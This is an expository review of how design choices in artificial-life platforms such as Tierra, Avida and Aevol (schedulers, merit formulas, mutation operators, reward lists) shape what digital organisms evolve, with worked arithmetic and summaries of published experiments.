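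Hosts must perform a logic operation to get the resource they need to reproduce, but performing it exposes them to any parasite that performs the same operation. Zaman and colleagues modelled this on viruses that enter bacteria through the receptors the bacteria use to feed. Each organism could hold only two threads, so a host that created a second thread itself would have had no room for a parasite. The experimenters blocked this easier defence by withholding the instructions for creating threads.

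Even the predator-like cycles depended on the setting for how much of a host's processor time parasites took. Host and parasite numbers cycled when parasites took all of it, but settled down when they took half.

Parasites increased diversity in both Tierra and Avida. In a single comparison in Tierra, Ray started a community with 20 sizes of host and no mutation. After 30 million instructions, 8 sizes remained without a parasite and 16 with one, counting the parasite. In Avida, Zaman and colleagues made 50 runs with parasites and 50 without, and measured diversity by the Shannon index, which rises with the number of host types and with how evenly the population is divided among them. The index was 1.78 higher with parasites, and still 1.15 higher when they stopped mutation halfway through. These figures exclude runs in which the parasites died out.

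In a larger study, *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues tested whether parasites make their hosts more complex. They again made 50 runs with parasites and 50 without, each lasting 500,000 updates. The first hosts could perform only NOT, one of the two simplest of nine logic operations. The hardest, EQU, gives a 1 wherever two inputs have the same bit and takes at least five NANDs. Hosts gained nothing extra for performing harder operations. EQU evolved in none of the 50 populations without parasites and in 17 of the 50 with them, even though the parasites eventually died out in 12 of those 50.

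Zaman and colleagues explain this by the parasites' "memory" of earlier hosts. Most hosts performed a single operation, but parasites often performed four or five, including ones that few hosts still used. A host that switched back to an old operation was therefore no safer, and had to evolve a new, usually harder one. To test this, they ran contests between one host and one parasite at a time, keeping only a single successful mutant at each step. That removed most of the advantage of infecting older host types, and the hosts became no more complex than those that evolved without parasites.

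They also tested whether the increase in host complexity depended on the parasites continuing to evolve in response to the hosts. In one treatment they froze the mix of parasite types at its state halfway through an earlier run. In another they replayed the changes recorded in an earlier run, whatever the new hosts did. In both treatments, hosts became more complex than they did without parasites, but less complex than when the parasites could respond. The frozen treatment is the better evidence, because hosts wiped out the parasites in only three of its 49 runs. In the replay treatment they did so in 30 populations, so many of those hosts spent part of the run without parasites.

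Complexity levelled off at about the same value whether the first hosts could perform EQU or NOT, although it fell at first in the runs that began with EQU.

The rule for infection probably made much more difference, because it tied a host's defence to the trait that the experimenters measured. A host could escape only by changing which logic operations it performed, and only two of the nine, NOT and NAND, take a single NAND. Once parasites could perform both, hosts could escape only by evolving more complex operations. Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that the form of the interaction strongly constrained how hosts evolved. Tierra's parasites put no such pressure on logic, because they infected hosts through a template. In the one run that Ray followed in detail, the organisms that evolved after the parasites had shorter genomes than the ancestor.

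## Division of processor time

Short genomes did well in Ray's soups partly because of how he set Tierra's scheduler, the part of the operating system that divides processor time among the organisms. The scheduler affects how soon each organism finishes copying itself, so it acts as a selection pressure. An experimenter can apply that pressure without noticing, because the real computer has to run the organisms in some order and the scheduler can look like bookkeeping.

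### The slicer in Tierra

Tierra's scheduler, the slicer, runs the organisms from a circular queue. A newborn joins just ahead of its mother, so every other organism has a turn before the newborn gets its first.

The slice can be the same for every organism or can depend on genome length. Ray (1995), in *Time Sharing*, describes a slice proportional to length raised to a power, which can be written as c × Lᵖ, where L is the length and c is a constant. He states that powers below 1 favour short genomes, powers above 1 favour long ones, and a power of exactly 1 is neutral. The reason can be derived from the cost of copying:

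1. The ancestor executes about ten instructions for each one it copies, so a program that copies in the same way needs to execute about 10L.
2. Each turn lets it execute c × Lᵖ.
3. It therefore needs 10L ÷ (c × Lᵖ) turns, which is proportional to L¹⁻ᵖ.

The table works this out for two programs that copy equally efficiently, one 40 instructions long and the other 80. The constant c is set so that the longer program always gets 25 instructions per turn. (Real slices are whole numbers, so the fractions are averages.)

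| Power p | Slice, 40-instruction program | Slice, 80-instruction program | Turns to copy, 40 | Turns to copy, 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 25 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 25 | 64 | 32 |

These differences compound. Suppose a soup starts with one program of each length, p is 0 and nothing dies. After 160 turns, the short programs have doubled in number ten times and the long ones five times, so there are 1,024 short programs and 32 long ones.

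Smaller differences in length had less effect than the formula implies. Ray switched off mutation and ran a 79-instruction program against longer ones, in soups that favoured short genomes. Against programs of 80 or 81 instructions, it settled into a stable cycle and neither side won. Against longer programs the cycles were irregular, starting at 82 instructions, but the shorter program had no clear advantage until its rival was 90 instructions long. A 93-instruction rival died out after the system had executed about six million instructions. By the formula, the 79-instruction program needed 12 per cent fewer turns than the 90-instruction one, so a difference of a few per cent was too small to decide these contests. Inefficient copying mattered more. One 89-instruction program, which executed about 40 per cent more instructions than normal to copy itself, died out before the system had executed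 a million.

The sample settings in Ray's 1998 manual favour short genomes, although they give the power as 1, which makes the run easy to misread as neutral. Another setting in the same file turns off the dependence on length, so the power has no effect and slices are based on a fixed 25 instructions, with some random variation.

### Whether proportional slices are neutral

At p = 1 the two programs in the table need the same number of turns, but the shorter one needs half as much memory, the other scarce resource. Whether this helps the shorter program depends on which organisms benefit from the saved space.

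Suppose that short and long programs both reproduce once every T rounds of the queue and that the reaper kills organisms without regard to length. Long programs have larger daughters, so the reaper has to kill more organisms to make room for them, but those extra deaths fall on short and long programs alike. Both kinds therefore have the same birth rate and the same death rate per organism. Neither displaces the other, even though a soup of only short programs would hold twice as many organisms as a soup of only long ones.

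That derivation assumes that every program gets the memory it requests. If free memory is broken into small gaps and long programs have to wait for a large enough one, short programs have an advantage. They also make fewer copying errors. Ray usually set the rate at one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At that rate an 80-instruction genome is miscopied roughly 3 to 8 per cent of the time, and a 40-instruction genome about half as often. Fixed overhead slightly offsets these advantages. The ancestor executes about 13 instructions outside its copy loop, and a 40-instruction program with the same overhead would need 1.6 per cent more turns than the ancestor.

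A bigger problem is that Tierra measures an organism's size by the memory it occupies, which may be more than its code uses. When time slices are proportional to size (p = 1), a program that reserves twice as much memory as it needs gets slices twice as long. If it still copies only its genome, it needs half as many slices to reproduce.

At the end of a run of fifteen billion instructions, Ray found a 36-instruction program that had doubled its share of processor time, apparently by reserving twice the memory it needed. It copied three instructions on each pass through its loop. Each pass took 18 executed instructions, three of which were needed only because of the doubling. With twice the processor time, it copied as fast as a program with an ordinary share that needed only nine per pass. The extra memory is inferred from Ray's manual, which lists an organism with an unrolled loop under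 a size of 72, exactly twice 36.

The manual's sample settings limit this trick by preventing a program from dividing until it has copied instructions into at least 70 per cent of the daughter's block. The program can therefore claim at most about 1.4 times as much memory as it fills.

Time slices proportional to genome length remove the penalty for having a long genome, but they can also reward an organism for occupying memory it doesn't use. MacTierra's *Soup settings*, a page of documentation for a Macintosh version of Tierra, reports that under these supposedly neutral slices, organisms evolved that were large enough to get plenty of processor time but used only a small part of their space. MacTierra therefore has an option that gives more time to "lean" organisms, those that use a larger proportion of their genome to produce offspring.

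### What evolved under each rule

Ray tried dividing processor time in ways that favoured short genomes, in ways that favoured long ones, and in proportion to genome length. Small parasites multiplied when short genomes had the advantage. He used this rule for all the communities whose ecology he studied in detail, including those in which he tested whether parasites preserve diversity. In that test, only the smallest hosts survived without parasites.

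The scheduler may also help explain the organisms that could reproduce only in groups. Ray thought group living had spread because it allowed shorter genomes. These organisms were 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, partly because their templates had shrunk from four no-ops to three. Three no-ops allow only eight different templates, and passing the instruction pointer between neighbours helped the organisms manage with so few. If time slices had been proportional to genome length, being shorter would probably have helped them much less.

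When time slices favoured long genomes, programs usually grew steadily until they levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions. These long programs were not just several copies of a shorter one joined end to end. In one run, growth showed no sign of levelling off, and genomes passed 23,000 instructions.

With proportional slices, genomes stayed 80 to 89 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, depending on the run. Organisms of about 400 to 800 instructions then took over within one or two million executed instructions. The sample log in Ray's manual records about ten generations in four million executed instructions. If generations passed at a similar rate in these runs, the takeover lasted about five generations at most, after several hundred in which length had hardly changed.

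The communities of larger organisms also alternated between long stable periods, when one or two sizes dominated, and periods of upheaval, when none did. In the most chaotic periods, no organism produced offspring of its own length. Ray followed these runs for up to 2.86 billion instructions and never saw a community shift to substantially larger or smaller sizes.

So the scheduler, like the instruction set, affected whether evolution looked gradual or punctuated. But Ray's results do not show how much of the difference the slicer caused. In the runs with proportional slices, he also let template searches reach 10,000 instructions, instead of his usual 200 to 400, so that large organisms could evolve if size brought any advantage in copying. He noted that the search limit itself affects selection for size. It is also unclear whether the organisms of 400 to 800 instructions copied themselves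 better or, like those in MacTierra, got extra processor time for space they barely used. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to change only the power and record how much of its genome each organism used.

### Base merit in Avida

Avida has no adjustable exponent, but its formula for merit has a similar effect. An organism's merit is its base merit multiplied by the bonus it has earned for rewarded tasks. In their overview of the platform, Ofria, Bryson and Wilke also call merit the metabolic rate.

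DragonFly BSD, an operating-system project, hosts a copy of Avida's source code. In DragonFly BSD's copy, the normal measure of fitness is:

fitness = base merit × bonus ÷ gestation time

Gestation time is the number of instructions an organism executes to produce an offspring. It rises roughly in proportion to genome length, because most of those instructions are spent copying the genome. If base merit also rises in proportion to length, the two effects cancel, as they do in Tierra at p = 1. If base merit is constant, short genomes have the same advantage as they do in Tierra at p = 0.

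The code offers eight options for base merit. It does not explain the purpose of each, but their effects follow from the formula.

| Base merit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Full genome length | Removes the penalty for long genomes, but also rewards code that does nothing |
| Length copied | Removes the penalty for copying more code, but gives no credit for space left unfilled |
| Length executed | Gives no credit for code that never runs |
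| Smallest of these three lengths | Gives no credit for space left unfilled or for code that never runs |
| Square root of the smallest | Favours short genomes, but less strongly than a constant does |
| Processor cycles used | Largely cancels gestation time, so slow copying costs little |
| Count of one chosen instruction | Lets the experimenter reward or penalize that instruction directly |
| Constant | Favours whatever copies itself in the fewest steps |

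Suppose an organism has 100 instructions, copies all of them and executes 60. A mutation then adds 20 instructions that never run, which increases gestation time by about 20 per cent. If base merit is the full length or the copied length, it also rises by 20 per cent, and fitness stays the same. If base merit is the executed length, the smallest of the three or a constant, it doesn't change, and fitness falls by about 17 per cent. An experiment on whether evolution removes useless code from genomes could therefore give either answer, depending on this setting.

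Even when merit counts only executed code, an organism can gain by running code that does nothing useful. Suppose that copying takes five steps per instruction, so the original organism needs 500 steps. If a mutation makes it execute the 40 instructions it used to skip, its gestation time rises by 8 per cent, but its base merit rises from 60 to 100. Its fitness rises by more than half, although it has gained no new ability. Taking the smallest of the three lengths does not prevent this, since all three are now 100.

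With the square-root option, the code rounds base merit down to a whole number, so lengths from 49 to 63 all give 7, and 64 gives 8. An insertion that takes a genome from 63 to 64 instructions raises merit by 14 per cent, which far outweighs the extra copying time, but one that takes it from 62 to 63 leaves merit unchanged.

Other rules block some of the cruder ways of exploiting base merit. According to Ofria and colleagues, a division fails if the organism has executed less than half of its own code or has copied instructions into less than half of the offspring's memory. Avida can also kill organisms after they execute a set number of instructions, which by default is proportional to genome length. A fixed limit would put organisms with long genomes at a disadvantage even when base merit compensated them for copying time, because some would die before finishing their first copy.

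Some experimental evidence suggests that the choice of base merit affects what evolves. In *The Genetic coding style of digital organisms*, Gerlee and Lundh evolved Avida organisms under different base-merit rules and mutation rates, then compared how the genomes were written. They found that the base-merit rule and the mutation rates affected different aspects of coding style. This is a good reason to report the base-merit rule, but a difference in style does not show whether one rule helps populations evolve new abilities faster than another.

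Physis, another platform for digital organisms, defines merit and fitness much as Avida's code does. According to its documentation page *Class Merit*, merit is the number of executed or copied instructions multiplied by bonuses, and fitness is merit divided by gestation time.

### Exact and random shares

After Avida calculates each organism's merit, a scheduler uses it to divide processor time among them. Ofria and colleagues describe two schedulers. The deterministic one keeps each organism's total processor time as close as possible to its exact share. The probabilistic one chooses the next organism to run at random, with probability proportional to merit, so the shares are right on average but vary from moment to moment.

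In a population of 3,600 organisms with equal merit, the deterministic scheduler gives each organism 30 instructions per update. The probabilistic scheduler also gives an average of 30, but with a standard deviation of about 5.5, so roughly a third of the organisms get fewer than 25 or more than 35. The relative variation shrinks over longer periods. By the time an organism has executed about 3,000 instructions, the standard deviation is about 2 per cent of its share.

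When mutation rates are low and one genotype makes up much of the population, the exact method can let organisms with the same program and merit fall into step with each other. Ofria and colleagues say that this occasionally causes odd effects. The default configuration they describe uses the probabilistic scheduler, which avoids the problem and runs about as fast in recent versions. Tierra's slices can vary at random for a similar reason. According to MacTierra's documentation, the variation prevents periodic effects when organisms reproduce in step.

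No well-known experiment seems to compare Avida's two schedulers, so it is hard to say how often synchronization has affected published results. The most informative test would use the same ancestor and settings under both schedulers, with a low mutation rate, because organisms are most likely to synchronize under that condition.

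## Mutation operators and genome length

The scheduler can favour long or short genomes, but how genomes gain or lose instructions depends on the mutation operators, the rules by which the software alters genomes. Designers choose which operators to include, how often each one acts, and at what point in an organism's life.

### What can change a genome

Tierra has three mutation operators. It flips random bits anywhere in the soup (background flips), so that no organism can live forever, and it flips bits while organisms copy themselves. It also occasionally executes instructions incorrectly, so an instruction to add one may add two or nothing. In a soup full of ancestors, background flips matter about as much as copying errors, because a genome receives about 0.04 background flips in the time an organism takes to copy itself.

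Avida gives the experimenter more choice. Bryson and Ofria applied all mutations at division, whereas LaBar and Adami (2016) applied substitutions during copying and insertions and deletions at division (*Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*). Gupta, LaBar and colleagues (2015) inserted and deleted segments of varying length (*Evolution of genome size in asexual populations*, the preprint of *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms*).

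| Operator | When it acts | Rate | Direct effect on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background bit flip (Tierra) | At any time | One per 10,000 instructions the system executes | None |
| Copying error (Tierra) | During copying | One per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied | None |
| Faulty execution (Tierra) | When an instruction runs | Low | None |
| Copying error (Avida, LaBar and Adami) | During copying | 0.01 per instruction copied | None |
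| Substitution (Avida, Bryson and Ofria) | At division | 0.0025 per site | None |
| Insertion or deletion of one instruction (Avida) | At division | 0.0005 per site for each (Bryson and Ofria) or 0.005 per division for each (LaBar and Adami) | One instruction |
| Duplication or deletion of a segment (Avida, Gupta and colleagues) | At division | 0.05 per generation | Up to 10 per cent |

None of Tierra's operators inserts or deletes an instruction. Length changes when a program measures itself wrongly, as in the parasites that arise from a single flipped bit. Such mistakes are common because more than half of the ancestor consists of templates. Ray worked out that four of the five possible bit flips in a no-op turn it into an instruction that isn't a no-op, which destroys or resizes the template. The fifth turns it into the other no-op, which changes the template's pattern. In one run, organisms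 lost the template at their end and instead calculated their length by doubling the distance to a template in the middle, the same shortcut that locked in genome lengths in Avida.

Faulty execution can also change genome length. If the copy loop advances its reading address by two places instead of one, it skips an instruction. The daughter still fills 80 places, because the counter still runs to 80, but its end template is one place closer to its beginning. If the daughter still works, it measures itself as 79 instructions long, and its own offspring are one instruction shorter.

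Some variation comes from sources that no setting controls. In Tierra, sloppy copying by parasites kept populations evolving without mutation. In Avida, a program may divide in the wrong place and produce one genome that is too long and another that is too short. LaBar and Adami note that both usually fail to reproduce, but occasionally one survives and its descendants have genomes of a very different length. The experimenter can't set the rate of this mutation because it depends on how each program divides.

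*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, reports that Avida organisms evolved a way to double their genomes in one step. This happened when a genome had an odd number of instructions and a mutation put a second copy instruction in the copy loop, so that the loop copied two instructions between checks for the end of the genome. In a genome of 101 instructions, the end falls halfway through a pair, so the check misses it. Because Avida genomes are circular, copying continues from the beginning, and the check finds the end only after 202 instructions. By default, Avida lets genome length change by up to 100 per cent per generation, just enough for a doubling. Gupta and colleagues lowered the limit to 10 per cent, which would have prevented it.

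### The cost of length in errors

When mutation rates apply to each site, a longer genome has more mutations. Bryson and Ofria's three rates add up to 0.0035 per site, so each site has a 0.9965 probability of not mutating. The probability that a genome of L instructions has no mutations is therefore 0.9965^L, which is about 70 per cent for 100 instructions and 50 per cent for 200.

An experimenter can instead fix the expected number of mutations per genome. If that number is 0.35 at every length, about 70 per cent of offspring have no mutations, whether the genome has 100 instructions or 800.

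But an error matters only if it hits code that does something. The table shows the effect of adding idle instructions to a genome with 100 working ones, assuming that mutations in idle code do not disrupt the working code.

| Total length | No errors anywhere, 0.0035 per site | No errors in working code, 0.0035 per site | No errors in working code, 0.35 per genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
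| 200 | 50% | 70% | 84% |
| 400 | 25% | 70% | 92% |
| 800 | 6% | 70% | 96% |

When the mutation rate is set per site, idle code is harmless apart from the time it takes to copy, because only working code adds to the burden of harmful mutations. If the rate is instead fixed per genome, idle code protects working code by absorbing some of the mutations. A population might therefore accumulate useless instructions under a per-genome rate and discard them under a per-site rate, even if the scheduler treats length the same way in both cases.

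### Letting the mutation rate evolve

Experimenters usually set the mutation rate themselves, but they can also let it evolve. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, tested whether selection would find the rate that produces the most improvement in the long run. They first looked for that rate directly, by evolving populations of 3,600 Avida organisms at 15 fixed rates for about 15,000 generations, with 50 runs at each rate. Genomes always had 100 instructions, and substitution was the only operator. Final fitness was highest at about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation, a rate at which fewer than 1 per cent of offspring are exact copies. (Very high rates can favour genomes that tolerate mutation, an effect called survival of the flattest.)

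Clune and colleagues then gave each organism its own mutation rate, which its offspring inherited with small random changes. The rates settled far below 4.6, the best fixed rate, whether they started at 10 or at 0.001. Those that started at 10 passed through the best rate on their way down. On a logarithmic scale where each unit is a factor of ten, average fitness reached 14.45 at the best fixed rate, but only 4.61 in populations whose rates started at 10 and 1.23 in those whose rates started at 0.001.

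To find out why, they ran contests between organisms that differed only in mutation rate. Organisms that never mutated drove out those with the best long-term rate within 40 generations in all 50 contests. Most mutations with any effect are harmful and reduce a lineage's fitness immediately, while the rare improvements may take many generations to appear.

Clune and colleagues suspected that this delay was long because Avida's fitness landscape is rugged, meaning that a population often has to pass through less fit genomes to reach a better one. They tested this in a simplified version of Avida with genomes of ten instructions, each either A or B. Fitness depended only on how many of each a genome contained, so they could put a valley of low fitness between two peaks and choose its width. The evolved mutation rates were close to the best rate when there was no valley or a narrow one, but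 orders of magnitude below it when the valley was wider.

In a separate test, Clune and colleagues removed the delay by placing one high-rate organism on the far side of the valley at the start. Lineages with a quarter of the best rate then won no contests, compared with 24 of 250 when every organism started on the near side.

However, the width of a fitness valley depends on the mutation operators. If a population can change only one instruction at a time, three harmful mutations in a row are a serious obstacle, but a duplication might cross the same valley in one mutation. Clune and colleagues varied the ancestor, the rewards and the way mutation rates changed, and every time selection failed to find the best rate. But genome length was fixed, so lineages could not reduce their errors by becoming shorter. The experiments are strong evidence that selection favors mutation rates that help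 in the short term over those that are best in the long term, but the gap between the evolved rate and the best one may be different in a system with other operators.

### Mutation rate and genome size

Gupta and colleagues evolved 100 Avida populations with variable-length genomes at each of six substitution rates, from 0.0025 to 0.1 per site, for 200,000 generations. Each population had 3,600 organisms and descended from an ancestor with 20 instructions. Higher rates led to shorter genomes, with a rank correlation of −0.72 between mutation rate and length. Populations with longer genomes also evolved more logic operations.

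In another 40 runs, the highest and lowest rates were swapped halfway through. The long genomes then began to shrink and the short ones to grow. This is better evidence than the correlation because it shows the same populations responding to a change in the rate.

The mix of mutations also changed with the rate, though, because segment insertions and deletions stayed at 0.05 per generation. For the 20-instruction ancestor, there was one substitution for every insertion or deletion at the lowest rate and 40 at the highest. Gupta and colleagues attribute the short genomes to the burden of harmful mutations, and the table above shows why that burden grows with the amount of working code. They also found that short genomes packed several functions into the same instructions, so each harmful mutation did more damage.

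At the lowest rate, insertions were usually beneficial and deletions usually harmful. When a lineage gained a new logic operation, an insertion had occurred within the previous 20 ancestors in 87 per cent of cases, and a deletion in 60 per cent. Part of the 87 per cent must therefore reflect how common such changes were, which weakens it as evidence that populations first gain code and then find a use for it. The operator may also have helped, because each insertion duplicated a stretch of the organism's own genome and so could add working code at once.

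### Population size and the mix of operators

LaBar and Adami tested mutation operators more directly. Their main question was whether small or large populations evolve greater complexity. They measured complexity by the number of logic operations an organism performed. They evolved 100 populations of each size for 250,000 generations, starting from a 15-instruction ancestor.

Genomes grew most in the smallest and largest populations, to medians of 35 instructions with ten organisms and 36 with 10,000. Populations of ten evolved a median of four logic operations, compared with one in populations of 1,000 or 10,000 and none at sizes between ten and 1,000. But 47 of the 100 populations of ten died out after their genomes grew large and accumulated harmful mutations.

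The smallest and largest populations evolved genomes of similar length for different reasons. In a small population, chance strongly influences which variants survive, and selection cannot reliably remove a mutation that lowers fitness by less than about 1/N, where N is the number of organisms. This threshold is 10 per cent when N = 10 and 1 per cent when N = 100. Adding one instruction to a 15-instruction genome makes copying take roughly 7 per cent longer, so the insertion can spread by luck in the population of 10, but selection usually removes it in the population of 100. Genomes grew in very large populations because these produced enough mutations to include rare beneficial insertions.

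LaBar and Adami then repeated the experiment with one mutation setting changed at a time.

| Mutation setting | Effect on populations of ten | Comparison with other sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Median of four logic operations; 47 of 100 died out | Small and large populations evolved the longest genomes |
| Substitutions fixed at 0.15 per genome | Median of two logic operations; none died out | Populations of ten still had the highest median |
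| Insertions add only a blank instruction | 98 of 100 died out | Very small and large populations still did best |
| Nine deletions for every insertion | One of 100 died out | Only the largest populations had a median above zero |

A fixed mutation rate prevented extinction, as expected from the earlier arithmetic, because larger genomes no longer had more substitutions. It also halved the median number of logic operations, so some of the small populations' success had come from the extra mutations in longer genomes.

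The blank instructions could not be useful until a later mutation changed them. Large populations still evolved long genomes and new operations, so they did not need immediately beneficial insertions. This result also makes it less likely that Gupta and colleagues saw genomes grow only because their operator duplicated working code.

When deletions outnumbered insertions, the small populations' advantage disappeared. This seriously limits the claim that small populations favour complexity, because deletions outnumber insertions across the tree of life, especially in bacteria. The equal rates common in Avida experiments are therefore less realistic. The finding that large populations can evolve complexity held under both changes to insertions and deletions.

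### Large rearrangements in Aevol

Living chromosomes also lose, duplicate, reverse and move long stretches of DNA. Aevol, a platform developed at the French research institute Inria, includes operators for all of these changes. *In silico experimental evolution* describes each organism as having a circular, double-stranded chromosome of 0s and 1s, in which noncoding regions separate the genes. The software translates each gene into an abstract protein, and the combined effect of the proteins determines what the organism can do. The software also copies the genome, so a long genome takes no more time to copy than a short one.

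Even so, noncoding code can be harmful in Aevol. Suppose that a large deletion removes everything between two random points on the chromosome, which is half the chromosome on average. At a rate of 0.00001 per site, a chromosome of 10,000 sites undergoes 0.1 such deletions per replication. Adding 10,000 noncoding sites raises this to 0.2, and the expected loss of genes doubles because each deletion still removes half the genes on average.

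In *A long-term evolutionary pressure on the amount of noncoding DNA*, Knibbe, Coulon and colleagues (2007) found that this indirect selection affected how much noncoding code genomes kept. Genomes accumulated noncoding code at low mutation rates and became compact at high ones, even though the model did not directly penalize size. Rearrangements also supply variation that a lineage needs to improve, so the best amount of noncoding code is not always zero. *Evolutionary coupling between the deleteriousness of gene mutations and the amount of non-coding sequences* reports that when mutations in genes were more harmful, genomes evolved shorter stretches between genes, so that rearrangements hit fewer genes at each replication.

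Mathematical models support the idea that the operators are responsible. In *A Model for Genome Size Evolution*, local mutations limit only the coding part of the genome, but adding large rearrangements limits the noncoding part too. A more recent model, *Structural Mutations Set an Equilibrium Noncoding Genome Fraction*, adds an opposing force, because insertions are more likely than deletions to be harmless. The balance between these forces sets the noncoding fraction, which depends only on mutation biases and on population size multiplied by mutation rate. LaBar and Adami's results in Avida also changed with population size and with the ratio of deletions to insertions.

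Aevol has also produced complexity that selection did not reward. In *The complexity ratchet*, Liard, Parsons and colleagues (2020) gave populations of 1,024 organisms a target that a single gene could match. They did 100 runs of 270,000 generations at each of three mutation rates. In Aevol, a protein's effect is a triangle on a graph, and the triangles add up. The target was a single triangle, so they called an organism simple if all its triangles had the same position and width, and complex otherwise.

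Most populations became complex, although the complex organisms were much less fit than the simple ones and were no better at tolerating mutations or producing improvements. Once complex, they almost never became simple again. Liard and colleagues explain this by the way mutations interact:

1. A gene produces a triangle slightly to the left of the target.
2. A second gene adds a little on the right. The total fits better, so the second gene spreads.
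3. A mutation then moves the first triangle to exactly the right place. Earlier it would have been an improvement, but with the second gene still contributing, the total now overshoots the target.
4. Selection removes that mutation, and the lineage goes on improving by adding further corrections.

Selection drives each step of this ratchet, even though the resulting organisms are worse than simple ones. When Liard and colleagues removed selection, organisms quickly lost their complexity, so random mutation alone cannot explain the ratchet. It is less clear how much the ratchet depends on Aevol's mutation operators. Duplications supply spare genes that can turn into corrections, and a system without duplications might produce complex organisms less often.

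Raising the mutation rate usually reversed the ratchet. Complex organisms lost complexity and often became simple, because large amounts of coding sequence are hard to preserve when errors are frequent. Gupta and colleagues saw something similar in Avida, where genomes shrank after the substitution rate rose, so the effect does not depend on large rearrangements. But both platforms applied these mutation rates to each site. A fixed rate per genome would remove this reason for genomes to shrink, because a shorter genome would not receive fewer mutations.

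## Resources and rewards

In Avida, which variants spread depends largely on a list of rewards that the experimenter writes. The standard list covers nine logic operations. If all 32 bits of an organism's output match the right answer for a listed operation, Avida multiplies the organism's merit, which increases its share of processor time. Unlike the sorting task, these operations earn no partial credit, and an organism can earn each reward only once in its life.

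| Operations | NANDs needed | Merit multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply together, so performing all nine operations raises merit by a factor of 2²⁵, or about 34 million. Experimenters can make rewards depend less on difficulty. Bryson and Ofria doubled merit for each of the 77 operations in their environment, however hard it was.

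### Building EQU from simpler operations

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used the default rewards to study how evolution produces a feature with many interdependent parts. Their example was the operation EQU. The shortest program they could write to perform it had 19 instructions. Each population started with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could only copy itself, and ran for 100,000 updates, or about 16,000 generations at the ancestor's speed. The populations differed only in which operations earned a reward.

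| Rewarded operations | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 reward lists, with ten populations for each. Eight lists left out one simpler operation and 28 left out two. EQU evolved at least once under every list, so no single simpler operation or pair was indispensable. The difference between 46 and 34 per cent could be due to chance, but the difference between 23 and zero could not. The populations rewarded only for EQU failed despite trying more genomes, an average of 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million in the populations rewarded for everything. They tried more because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter.

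Lenski and colleagues could trace the exact line of descent that led to EQU. In the population they examined most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th step, counting only births at which the offspring differed from its parent. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. The first organism to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, but 22 of those 35 were also used for simpler operations. The final mutation therefore completed a program that had evolved largely through selection for simpler operations. In all 23 populations that evolved EQU, the parent of the first organism to perform it could already perform at least four simpler operations, and the median was seven.

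One harmful step, the 110th, destroyed NAND and cut fitness by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed that mutation in the first organism with EQU, EQU disappeared, so the harmful step had been necessary. The size of the rewards helps explain how the lineage survived it. Losing NAND halved merit. The next mutation added EQU, which multiplied merit by 32, but removed AND, which divided it by 4. Over the two steps, merit rose by a factor of 32 ÷ (2 × 4) = 4. If each operation had only doubled merit, the same two steps would have halved it, and the lineage would probably have died out.

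In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed at least one other operation. Lenski and colleagues removed rewards from the list but did not test more equal rewards, so their results do not show how often EQU would evolve under them.

The mutation rate also helped. In a commentary on the experiment, Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution: The erratic path towards complexity*, calculated how often evolution should pass through a harmful step:

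1. A harmful mutation appears at rate μ₁ and lowers fitness by a fraction s. Its carriers persist for about 1/s generations.
2. During that time, a second mutation that turns the first into an advantage appears at rate μ₂.
3. The pair therefore arises at a rate of about μ₁μ₂/s.

In Lenski and colleagues' runs, each instruction had a 0.0025 probability of changing when copied, or 0.0001 for each of the 25 alternatives. A particular pair of mutations, the first of which halves fitness, should arise somewhere in a population of 3,600 about once in 14,000 generations, roughly the length of a run. If the mutation rate were a thousand times lower, the wait would be a million times longer. Barton and Zuidema therefore thought such pairs unlikely in most living species.

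The experiment shows that selection can build a complex operation from simpler ones when the simpler ones also earn rewards. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that these rewards "stacked the deck". They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that EQU never evolved when the simpler operations went unrewarded. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that selection can produce complex features, but it leaves open how often nature provides such a convenient series of steps. Barton and Zuidema point out that population genetics cannot settle this either, because it predicts how variants of a given fitness will spread, but not which variants a population can reach or how fit they will be. In Avida, the instruction set largely determines which variants are reachable, and the list of rewards largely determines their fitness.

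### When organisms use up the rewards

In these runs, a reward stayed the same however many organisms claimed it. Organisms did best by performing as many operations as possible, and the final dominant type in the closely studied population performed all nine. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* reports that researchers had used Avida with a single niche for seven years to understand this simpler case before studying ecosystems.

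To create more niches, an experimenter can tie each operation to a resource that organisms use up. In one of Bryson and Ofria's environments, 100 units of each resource flow in per update, and 1 per cent of the amount present flows out. An organism that performs the matching operation takes 0.25 per cent of the amount present, and its reward depends on how much it gets. If organisms take from the resource n times per update, the amount R settles where the inflow equals the losses:

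100 = 0.01R + 0.0025nR, so R = 100 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0025n)

| Organisms taking per update | Amount of resource | Each organism gets | All of them together get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 36 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 90 |
| 396 | 100 | 0.25 | 99 |

These numbers include only the organisms that take the resource in a given update, so the number of living organisms that use it is larger. Generations in Bryson and Ofria's experiments averaged about eight updates. If each organism took the resource once in its life, 36 organisms per update would mean about 290 users in a population of 3,600.

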